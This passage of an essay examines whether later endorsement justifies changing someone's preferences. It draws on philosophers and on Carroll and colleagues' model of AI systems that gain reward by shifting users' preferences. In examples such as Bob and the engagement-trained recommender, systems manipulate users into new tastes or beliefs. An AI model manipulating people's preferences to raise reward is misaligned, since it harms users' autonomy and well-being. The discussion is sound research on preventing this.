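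But Howard thinks Rawls goes too far. If the treatment simply implants approval, that approval does not help justify the treatment. The patient may instead develop new values over time and be able to defend them with reasons. The treatment caused those values, but all values have causes, including those people get from their upbringing. A strict rule against relying on an endorsement one has caused would also stop parents from citing a child's later love of the piano to justify the lessons.

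### Comparing the futures

Howard thinks the father went wrong by considering only how his son would feel with broken legs, and not how he would feel with sound ones. She proposes that a decision made for someone else has adequate support if that person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Piano lessons can pass this test if a child who never had them would grow up wishing he had. Like Harman, Howard doesn't compare how glad the person would be in each future, because the decision helps determine the values he judges it by.

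The son would have been glad either way, since a boy with sound legs is unlikely to regret having them. To decide between the two futures, Howard uses the philosopher Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously to fit the options they have left. The father breaks his son's legs to narrow what he can become, so he can't tell whether his son's gladness will reflect the value of clowning or a need to make the best of a restricted life. The gladness of a boy with sound legs raises no such doubt, so the father can see that he should leave the legs alone, even if he thinks a clown's life is the best there is.

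Stevie's mother also expects gladness in both futures, but Howard thinks she can reasonably deny that deafness narrows a life as broken legs do, because many of the hardships of deafness come from how other people treat deaf people. The comparison therefore doesn't settle her choice. One option may still be better, but she has to decide on other grounds.

The evening reader would probably be content with either kind of evening too, so Howard's comparison can't show which is better unless something is wrong with one of these attitudes. Her novels are still on the shelf, so the app hasn't obviously taken an option away. But if she is now too out of practice to concentrate on a long chapter, her gladness may be an adjustment to that loss. If so, the comparison would count against the app.

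Howard's rule gives no support to some changes that almost everyone would welcome. The man who came to love choral music would never have missed it if the streaming service had played him only rock. People seldom regret the lack of a taste they never acquired, so he too would have been content either way. The rule works best for people like Edna, who wanted to join the retirement plan all along and would have regretted missing it. Critics can use the rule to stop a company from relying on its users' gladness alone, but not to show that every change that fails it was wrong.

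### Where Harman and Howard disagree

Harman thinks future gladness about a decision is usually a good reason to make it, unless something cancels that reason. Howard thinks it is never enough on its own, and that anyone who appeals to it must show what else supports the decision.

Howard's best example against Harman is an ordinary choice between working on the paper and seeing an old friend. Harman would be glad if she worked, because the paper would be further along, and glad if she saw her friend, because the conversation would be a welcome break. Neither evening would transform her, so nothing obvious on Harman's list cancels the evidence her gladness provides, yet she can't tell from it which evening is better. Howard seems right that even small choices call for a comparison. The example also shows how easily preferences change. If being glad means preferring what happened to the alternative,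 Harman's preference must depend slightly on which evening she has had. Howard accepts this, and suggests that an evening with a friend can change what seems important without teaching you anything new about its value. An evening spent scrolling through a feed could change preferences in the same way.

They also disagree about attachments. Harman thinks gladness that comes from an attachment tells us little about which choice was best. Howard objects that this would discard evidence in the decisions where parents most need it, those that will shape who their child becomes. She would count such gladness as evidence and compare it across futures. Harman also leaves open whether a two-sided rule much like Howard's is correct, because that depends on whether reasonable aversions exist. Howard mistakenly reports that Harman rejects the rule.

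Harman and Howard disagree partly because they ask different questions. Harman asks what a person should do, whereas Howard asks how one person may treat another, and parents may do less than the best for a child. Howard's question fits companies better, but she focuses on parents partly to set aside whether the person deciding has the authority to decide. Parents have that authority and are supposed to form their children's tastes. A video company has no such role with its adult users, so it would have to show more than a parent does to justify changing their preferences.

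### A model of preferences that change

Computer scientists have encountered the same problem in training AI systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

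Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it received more reward for soothing her worries about her health than for encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set S of states of the world, a set A of actions, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a function R that gives each step a score, called a reward. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person might be in, and give each one its own reward function. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

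M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The rule T now gives the probability of moving from state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′ after action a. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change in θ need not be a lasting change in what someone wants.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each cognitive state favours the policies that score highest by its own reward function. If no policy is best according to every cognitive state that the person could reach, the process is "normatively ambiguous". Someone then has to decide whose scores to use, and Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of doing so. One of them, real-time reward, scores every step by the person's cognitive state at that step, θₜ. Another, final reward, scores every step by the cognitive state in which the person ends up,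 θ_H. The number of steps, H, is called the horizon. Adding up from t = 0 to H − 1, the two objectives are:

real-time reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scored by θₜ

final reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scored by θ_H

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Standard methods of training chatbots on human ratings are more like final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. An endorsement test that asks only the person after the change is also like final reward.

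### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories, and an AI system can either show him some or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He scores being shown them at −100 in his original state and +100 as a believer. The original Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he has come to believe them, while the believer wants it always to show them, even if he has stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

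Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first showing and the believer scores all the later ones. The totals also depend on how much the original Bob values being left alone, so the table gives them for values of 0 and 10 per step. The value of 10 comes from a companion example with the same structure.

| Horizon | Show theories at every step | Leave Bob alone, 0 per step | Leave Bob alone, 10 per step |
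|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | 30 |

Over one step, the system does better by leaving Bob alone. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories is at best equally good. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Under final reward, even a single step is enough for the system to favor changing Bob. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a believer and gives that step +100. If it leaves him alone, he stays as he was and gives the step 0 or 10. The original Bob would give being shown the theories −100, but that score is not counted because final reward uses only the preferences he ends up with. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as a "carte blanche" for influence.

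Supporters of final reward reasonably assume that people's judgments tend to improve with time and experience. But final reward gives full weight to the user's later judgment, whether he learned something or the system merely influenced him.

A defender of real-time reward might accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add scores over time and compare the original Bob's points with the believer's, and scholars dispute both assumptions. The defender could instead say that the numbers are wrong. If Bob dreads the change so much, his first score should be far below −100, and lower still if the change will last longer. But the believer could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

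Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the original person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns the system 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by keeping the person in a state where she scores both options higher.

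### The theorem on long horizons

Influencing Bob produces a net gain because the early loss happens once and the gains continue. Carroll and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a broad class of cases. Their theorem covers a finite, deterministic process with two cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁. The person starts in θ₀, enters θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influence action, and then cannot return to θ₀.

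Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

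If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing her. The proof relies on the loss from changing her being fixed, while the gain grows with the number of steps. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings in one extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after about a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because the system can change him back, but the arithmetic is similar.

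The condition depends only on how highly the changed person scores what she gets. For a feed that scores users by engagement, the condition would hold if a new taste kept people watching more each evening than their old tastes could, regardless of what else the new taste did for them.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait earns its reward immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that considers only one step favors it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A system can also plan further ahead than its design suggests. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, it should move towards a long-term planner's policy. This requires accurate predictions, which they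 acknowledge are hard to get in practice.

### The same numbers with a different story

In the companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100. Once she has worked out and has energy, she rates it +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

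The mathematics is the same as for Bob. Real-time reward favours nudging Diana from three steps on, and final reward favours it from the first step. But many people who object to what happens to Bob would welcome what happens to Diana, or at least find it much less troubling. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a correct way to treat each of them, the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify it. Any general objective would have to treat Bob and Diana alike.

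One could object that a more complete model would record what distinguishes the two cases. The researchers partly agree, but they think it would be very hard to capture all the relevant facts in scores collected from users. The cases seem to differ in what each person came to believe, how the system caused the change, and how the change affected the person's life. Diana's change may also be only a passing mood. None of this appears in her scores or Bob's.

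*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgments drift while they are giving feedback to an AI system. They may have stopped considering all the information in front of them, or they may still be working out what they think. Developers need to know which is happening, because they should ignore the drift in the first case and follow it in the second.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from the model and suggests treating it as an alignment failure when a system earns reward for acting against a user's true preferences. But the model doesn't specify which preferences are true. To condemn what happened to Bob on this ground, we would have to show that his original preferences were the true ones, and by the same argument it might then be wrong for the trainer to nudge Diana.

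Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that people in their model score actions and outcomes but cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another. The model can represent that the evening reader enjoys tonight's videos, but not whether she approves of how she came to want them. The researchers suggest that a richer version could let people score such changes directly. But she would still have to score the change using either her old preference for novels or her new one for videos, and someone would have to decide which to use.

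## Asking the earlier self and the selves that never developed

The evening reader's old and new preferences about her evenings conflict, but nobody has to choose between them if there is a fair way to count both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to do this in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023). He writes about governments that nudge people into choices that change their values, and he wants to repair the "as judged by themselves" test, which relies only on people's judgments after the nudge.

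An obvious fix is to ask users both before and after the change. The evening reader would have said no before she installed the app, so her change would fail this test. Pettigrew thinks the test is on the right track but approves too many changes. In a case he calls Unhappy Parent, a man without children values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value the first life at 12 and the second at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge to adopt would pass the test, yet it would move him from a life he values at 120 to one he will value at 12. An app could do the same to someone eager to install it. If it made her life seem duller, and life without the app duller still, she would prefer having the app both before and after.

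### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew calls the value that a person puts on a possible life at one moment a local utility. He argues that people should decide by a global utility, which averages the local utilities of their past, present and future selves, much as the head of a group decides on behalf of its members. Only the selves who would exist in a given life help to score it:

global utility of a life = Σ (weight of each self × value that self puts on the life)

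The weights add up to 1. Because a person may weight her selves differently before and after a nudge, the nudge is legitimate if her global utilities favour it at both times. In Unhappy Parent, if the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Life without children scores 120, so nudging him towards parenthood is not legitimate.

Some made-up numbers for the evening reader show how the test works. Each number measures how much one of her selves values a whole life with that kind of evening, which may differ from how much she enjoys tonight.

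| Self | Life with novels | Life with the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 10 | 4 |
| Self shaped by the feed | does not exist in this life | 9 |
| Self who kept reading | 8 | does not exist in this life |

If w is the weight of the earlier self, the two lives score:

novels = 10w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + 2w

feed = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Novels score higher than the feed when 8 + 2w > 9 − 5w, or when w is greater than one seventh. If only the later selves counted, the feed would score higher, 9 to 8. With equal weights, novels score higher, 9 to 6.5.

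The empty cells follow from Pettigrew's definition. The woman shaped by the feed may have come to despise novels, but her opinion of them doesn't affect the result, because she would not exist in the life with novels. A company therefore couldn't pass the test by making its users dislike everything else. The figure of one seventh assumes that the earlier self has the same weight in both lives. If her weight is a in the life with the feed and b in the life with novels, novels win when 5a + 2b is greater than 1.

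After a year with the app, the woman may feel little connection to her earlier self and give that self a weight of only one tenth. The feed then scores higher, 8.5 to 8.2. But the change still fails Pettigrew's test if, before the change, she would have given that self a weight of more than one seventh.

The test offers less protection against a very strong new want. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Happy Parent, a man values life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had adopted. Pettigrew first uses this case to show that the original test is too permissive, because it allows a government nudge towards adoption that seems wrong. But his own test also permits the nudge if the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, since parenthood then scores 38 and life without children scores 12. To block the nudge, he would need to give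 his present self more than 29/30 of the weight.

Similarly, if the evening reader came to value life with the feed at 30 instead of 9, novels would win only if her earlier self had more than 11/14 of the weight. A parent's love may deserve that much influence, but it is less clear that a taste for videos does when a company has trained the feed to hold her attention. As with Bob's scores, the calculation assumes that all her selves use the same scale.

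### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew lets the person choose the weights, within limits. She must give some weight to each of her selves, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent. Someone who now thinks eating meat is wrong may ignore the past self who valued it. Valuing short videos isn't abhorrent, so the evening reader can't ignore the woman she would become. She may also have to give extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to the future selves whom the decision will affect most. Otherwise she may favour the selves she identifies with or treat them all equally.

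Treating the selves equally protects adults much better than children. Suppose a woman starts using the feed at forty and counts each year since she was twenty as one self, and the scores stay the same. Her earlier selves' share would take 120 years to fall to one seventh. For a child who starts at ten and counts each year since she was five, it would take thirty years.

Someone who wants to nudge her has to find out her weights. Pettigrew suggests listening to how people talk about their future selves and looking at their past choices. He points out that governments already need this information for ordinary nudges, because whether a larger pension contribution serves a worker's ends depends on how much she cares about her retired self.

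If a person has never set such weights, as many people haven't, Pettigrew wants strong evidence that both before and after the nudge they would set them in a way that favours it. This evidence would probably be statistical and come from similar people who have thought about the question. A video company has plenty of data about similar people, but most of it comes from people who already use the feed, and the company profits if the evidence favours the nudge.

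Pettigrew thinks a government may not choose the weights for people who have none and rely on their approval afterwards. He doubts that autonomy explains why, because on some accounts people are autonomous if they endorse their ends and how they came to have them, as the nudged parent would. He objects instead that governments should not shape their citizens' ends, just as they should not put party propaganda in schools. He suggests that this may apply to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. A video app that takes an hour of someone's evening may not have that much power, so the objection may not apply to the company that runs it.

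Carroll and colleagues, who introduced the cases of Bob and Diana in their model of changing preferences, raise two further difficulties. If people reconsider their weights at every decision, they may make plans they later abandon, even if the weights are reasonable each time. The weights are also hard to separate from the scores. When the original Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, he may already have taken into account how little he cares about pleasing the believer he would become. Weighting his score would then count the same attitude twice.

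### Holding people to their first preferences

Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives that need no such weights. The simplest scores every step by the person's initial cognitive state, θ₀:

initial reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scored by θ₀

Developers could train the system to supply what a user wanted at the start. The system would then seem to have no reason to change her, since her new preferences would never count, but it would also hold her to wants she might outgrow. A therapy chatbot would encourage a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought if he approved of them when he began using it, even if he was about to question them. If Bob had started out as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing, it would convert him back. Asking him again every few months might not help, since he would probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

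Optimizing for initial reward can even favour changing someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every step at −10. By his initial scores, the system should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

### Scoring by a baseline

A designer can allow for ordinary change by asking how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts objective:

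natural shifts reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the system) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

At each step, the designer considers the preferences the person might have had by then without the system, and weights the score from each set of preferences by the probability that she would have had them. If the evening reader would have tired of novels anyway, the scores would reflect that change.

The natural shifts objective assigns no value to changes that people couldn't manage alone, though people often use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want such changes. Without the streaming service, the man who came to love choral music would have gone on listening only to rock, so his baseline preferences would never have favoured a motet. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have kept his ambition without the system, so under this objective the system should still push him into poetry. Carroll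 and colleagues also try a stricter rule that forbids any departure from the baseline, but in most of their examples the system can satisfy it only by doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues tested an earlier version of the idea in simulations in 2022, using random recommendations as the baseline. They trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for each item the user chose: one based on her current preferences, one on her initial preferences, and one on the preferences she would have had by then under random recommendations. This penalised the recommender for shifting her preferences towards items that scored poorly on the other two measures. The table compares this recommender with one that planned ahead for engagement alone.

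| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for engagement | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher sum is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the second system to maximise it. But users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to where they started. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, although it was about 30 percent. For comparison, Kuaishou's engineers reported gains in stay time of less than one percent.

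These results relied on perfect knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed. When the system had to learn this from records of past choices, the penalty still worked, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. But the learned model's estimate for the system without the penalty was 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company using such a model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how bad the one without the penalty was. The researchers had also set up the simulation so that manipulating users would be rewarded.

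Later work extends the modelling. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) considers a recommender that never shows harmful items, though its users can find them elsewhere. In its model, the best recommendations differ drastically depending on whether preferences can change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* moves from single users to populations, where the people around a user also matter.

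### A veto for every possible self

Instead of relying on one path of development, a designer could require every possible self to agree. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect if cognitive state θ scores every step. A policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ that the person could reach

The designer picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for one state without doing worse for another. Carroll and colleagues say the requirement generalises Pettigrew's test. It needs no weights or common scale, because it never compares one self's score with another's.

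Asking the earlier self and the selves that never developed works well when they mostly agree. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and the Taylor who became a teacher would prefer teaching, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare. In four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, unanimity permits only inaction or whatever the system would do by default. Requiring unanimity protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the couch, because she objects to being nudged when she is tired. In the fifth example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The best policy under unanimity is to make him anxious enough about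 dehydration to aim for three. The researchers found it hard to judge whether that was desirable.

Versions of the user who may never exist also have a veto. Suppose the evening reader had wanted for years to learn to cook, and the app could teach her. If a different sequence of videos could have made her despise home cooking, the person she would have become could block the lessons.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such caution makes the goal trivial, since doing nothing always passes. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. One limit restricts how far the system may shift her preferences, and another requires that her final self not be too dissatisfied with the path she took. Her later endorsement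 would then be necessary but not sufficient. The proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much shift and dissatisfaction to tolerate, which is much like setting the weights.

### A baseline when everyone has a feed

The natural shifts objective and the unanimity rule both depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing, but a feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a recommender based on upvotes might show it by default, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study real feeds most often compare them with posts in reverse chronological order. Others use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. The 2022 simulations used random recommendations as a stand-in for a user who could see everything available and choose for herself,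 an ideal that nobody could observe.

An experiment on X shows why a chronological feed can be a poor baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not produce a matching shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so their chronological feeds still reflected what the algorithm had shown them. The study concerned political attitudes, but the same could happen with other interests, such as baking.

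Keeping some people off the platform doesn't fully solve the problem, because they still live among people who use it. If the evening reader had refused to install the app, the friend who kept sending her links would still have been watching videos and talking about them, and she might have found reading novels lonelier. Suppose the self who kept reading would then value her life at 5 instead of 8. Pettigrew's calculation would favor novels only if the earlier self had more than two fifths of the weight, instead of more than one seventh.

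The right figure depends on whose decision is being judged. When she decides whether to install the app, her friends' habits are already fixed, so 5 is the relevant score. When a company decides whether to offer such a feed to everyone, the relevant comparison is with a world where her friends don't have it either. An experiment that takes the app away from a few thousand people can't show what they would want in that world.

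## Judging how the want arose or how the person fares

Two women watch short videos every evening, enjoy them equally and are equally glad to have the habit. One came to like videos after trying many other ways to spend her evenings. The other likes them because brainwashers implanted the taste overnight. Their minds are now alike, so anyone who trusts the brainwashed woman's gladness less must think it matters how she came to like the videos.

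Historical accounts of autonomy, or self-government, build on this intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), they make a person's autonomy depend on how she came to be the way she is. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing threatens autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the line between such influences and ordinary ones "extremely elusive". A feed is a hard case because it has more power over people than a friend with good recommendations but far less than a brainwasher.

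A critic of later endorsement can also set aside how the want arose and consider whether the change made the person's life better. On either view, her later gladness may be evidence that the change was acceptable, but it doesn't prove it.

### Christman's condition

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, the philosopher John Christman (1991) accepts that outside influences help to explain everyone's values, so he asks whether a person would have resisted the influence. In the version of his account that Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational, which for Christman rules out obvious contradictions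 among her beliefs and desires.

Frankfurt considered only how a person now regards her desire. Christman thinks inner harmony isn't enough, because manipulators could condition someone to have perfectly coherent desires, or even to lead a coherent life on the manipulators' terms.

It is hard to say whether the evening reader passes Christman's test, because its wording leaves open how much of the process she has to consider. If she had noticed on Tuesday that the app was showing her more baking because she had lingered over a baking video on Monday, she probably wouldn't have minded, and she might not have minded any later step either. But if someone had shown her the whole year at once, she might well have deleted the app.

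He revised the account in 2009. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the new conditions, which apply to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". She must be able to reflect critically on such a value, in varied conditions and in light of how she acquired it, without feeling alienated from it, and nothing may distort that reflection. Someone is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

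A taste for short videos may be too minor to count as an organizing value, but Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that feeds influence who people are as well as what they do. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a weekend.

In the revised account, the person can reflect after she has already changed. This makes it an endorsement test that also requires her to know how her want arose and to be able to think about it clearly. The man who came to love choral music seems to pass, since he learned that the streaming service was optimized only to keep him listening and still approved. To test the evening reader, someone would have to tell her that the app recorded what she lingered on, including when she was tired, and kept showing her whatever held her attention. They would then have to ask her more than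 once whether she approves, including when she is away from the sofa.

Knowing the history may not be enough. Christman raises this problem for a similar account by the philosopher Robert Young, since conditioning could be so strong that people still identify with a desire after they learn where it came from. Much therefore depends on what counts as distortion. If any influence on the standards by which someone judges her life is a distortion, the evening reader fails, but so does the pupil who learned to love poetry in a compulsory course. If only fatigue, craving, fear and the like count, the evening reader could pass even though the app gave her the standards she is using. Christman's account deals well with brainwashing because brainwashing damages people's ability to reflect, which a feed mostly doesn't do.

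Quante thinks the revised account is too weak for a different reason. Christman needs to allow for ordinary inner conflict, so he counts only deep alienation against a desire. A woman who was mildly uneasy about how she spent her evenings would still count as autonomous. Quante would rather treat people as autonomous by default and let others challenge that presumption. Evidence that a company had trained its feed on what people watched when they were exhausted might support such a challenge.

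### How people want to be changed

Christman resists listing forbidden ways of shaping preferences. For any process that seems to destroy autonomy, he says he can imagine someone who wants her choices formed that way and whose wish is truly her own. This suggests asking people which ways of changing their preferences they accept.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) want recommender systems to learn users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what they prefer. They object to methods that penalise a system for moving people away from a baseline, because some people welcome the move. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A feed that held him to his current diet would keep him from acquiring a taste he wants.

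People also have preferences about the means. He might be happy for good recipes to win him over but object to a system that showed him pictures of mushrooms whenever it calculated that he was hungry. Asking the earlier self about the means avoids a difficulty with asking about the result. The man who listened only to rock would have said that choral music wasn't for him, but he might gladly have let the service play him something unfamiliar once a week. The evening reader could have let the app learn from videos she finished but not from anything she watched after eleven at night.

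Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, though that describes a film's content and not its effect on viewers. The prediction would be difficult, judging by the errors in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. One video also has very little effect, so asking about each one separately would miss the effect of watching thousands. It would make more sense to ask people to consent to a kind of influence over several months.

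The researchers admit that a system could get around their proposal by first changing people's views about which preference changes are welcome. They expect those views to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change that wish too. Nobody knows how easily a recommender could change such views. A company could reduce the risk by asking new users which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable, before the feed has had time to affect them.

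A simpler proposal is for the system to show people what it has inferred. If it infers that someone loves 1970s musicals, she can say whether that's right. If it's wrong, the system can disregard the unusual week of activity that led to the inference.

Openness about how a preference was influenced helps, but it is a poor test by itself. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Yet people often grow fond of a song without knowing that repetition caused it, and few would say this wronged them. Ashton and Franklin think people can also be manipulated when they know exactly how the manipulation works.

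### Endorsement with limits on influence

Besides requiring later endorsement and limiting influence, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* sets three requirements. A system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her goals, identity and values. It must not worsen factual errors that shape her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, which for the evening reader might include staying in practice at reading long books.

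The limit on influence has a precise form. Let Δₜ be the distance, at time t, between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. A system must satisfy

Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is a cap for each step. The limits catch different failures. A system that brainwashed people into being grateful would pass the endorsement limit but exceed the cap on influence. A system that gave them a small but hateful new craving might stay under the cap, but they would reject it afterwards.

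However, because the formula adds up the distance from baseline at every step, a permanent change uses more of the budget every month. Suppose the man who loves choral music is 0.5 units from his baseline and the budget is 10. He exceeds it after twenty months because he still loves the music. If a system drove someone else a full unit from her baseline for nine months and she then recovered, she would use only 9. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it also limits distance. Adding up the movements from month to month would fit their purpose better, since a taste that arrived slowly and stayed would then use 0.5 units in total, however long it lasted.

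They deliberately leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest that in education, the right comparison may be with a human tutor instead of no help. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed alone works badly for people who would otherwise have remained addicted or violent. They would impose stricter requirements on systems with more influence over people.

### Does it matter what the company wanted?

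Some critics would dismiss the evening reader's endorsement because the company was aiming for engagement. Richard Thaler uses the word "sludge" for techniques that change people's behaviour in the interest of whoever uses them, and Franklin and colleagues say that commercial recommenders are designed with the platform's interest in mind. On this view, gladness that results from optimizing for engagement is no evidence of whether the change was good.

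But many people profit from the tastes they create. A piano teacher keeps her pupils by getting them to love the piano. Publishers helped shape the evening reader's love of novels, and they chose books partly because they would sell. If profit made endorsement worthless, her earlier preference for novels would be suspect too.

The critics need to show more than that a company selects for changes users endorse, because that selection alone need not make endorsement less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app could change people's tastes in 100 ways, 50 good for them and 50 bad. People would endorse 40 of the good changes and 10 of the bad ones, so a person who says a change was good for her is right four times out of five. If the company keeps only the changes people endorse, the same 40 and 10 remain. Every user is now glad of the change, and she is still right four times out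 of five.

Selecting for hours of use can make a user's endorsement of a change less reliable as evidence that the change was good. Suppose users endorse 50 changes, of which 40 are good and 10 are bad. If the bad ones lead to the most hours of use because they crowd out sleep and friends, the company might keep all 10 of them and only 10 of the good ones. A user who endorses a change would then be right half the time. But if the good ones lead to the most hours of use, the company might keep all 40 and few of the bad ones, and endorsement would become more reliable than before. The critics therefore have to show that, among the changes people endorse, the more engaging ones tend to be worse.

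The calculation also assumes a fixed set of possible changes, which is more realistic for a teacher or a shop than for a feed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms with restaurants. Unlike a restaurant, which knows what is in its food, a platform rarely observes how much good its content does. New kinds of content also appear daily, while menus change slowly. The researchers imagine a party host who can engineer potato chips precisely enough to maximise how many his guests eat. A search that precise has many more chances to find something people approve of that does them no good.

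Teachers also answer to parents, examiners and colleagues, who can object if a popular lesson teaches nothing. Shops have fewer such checks, but their customers have to decide whether each purchase is worth the money. Users of a feed don't face that decision, because they don't pay for the next video. These differences of degree give us reason to discount endorsement more for a feed than for a bookshop. We already discount endorsement for some ordinary businesses, since few people would accept a regular gambler's fondness for a casino as proof that it was good for him.

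### A legal rule about process and harm

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

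A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the system need not impair people's ability to make informed decisions.

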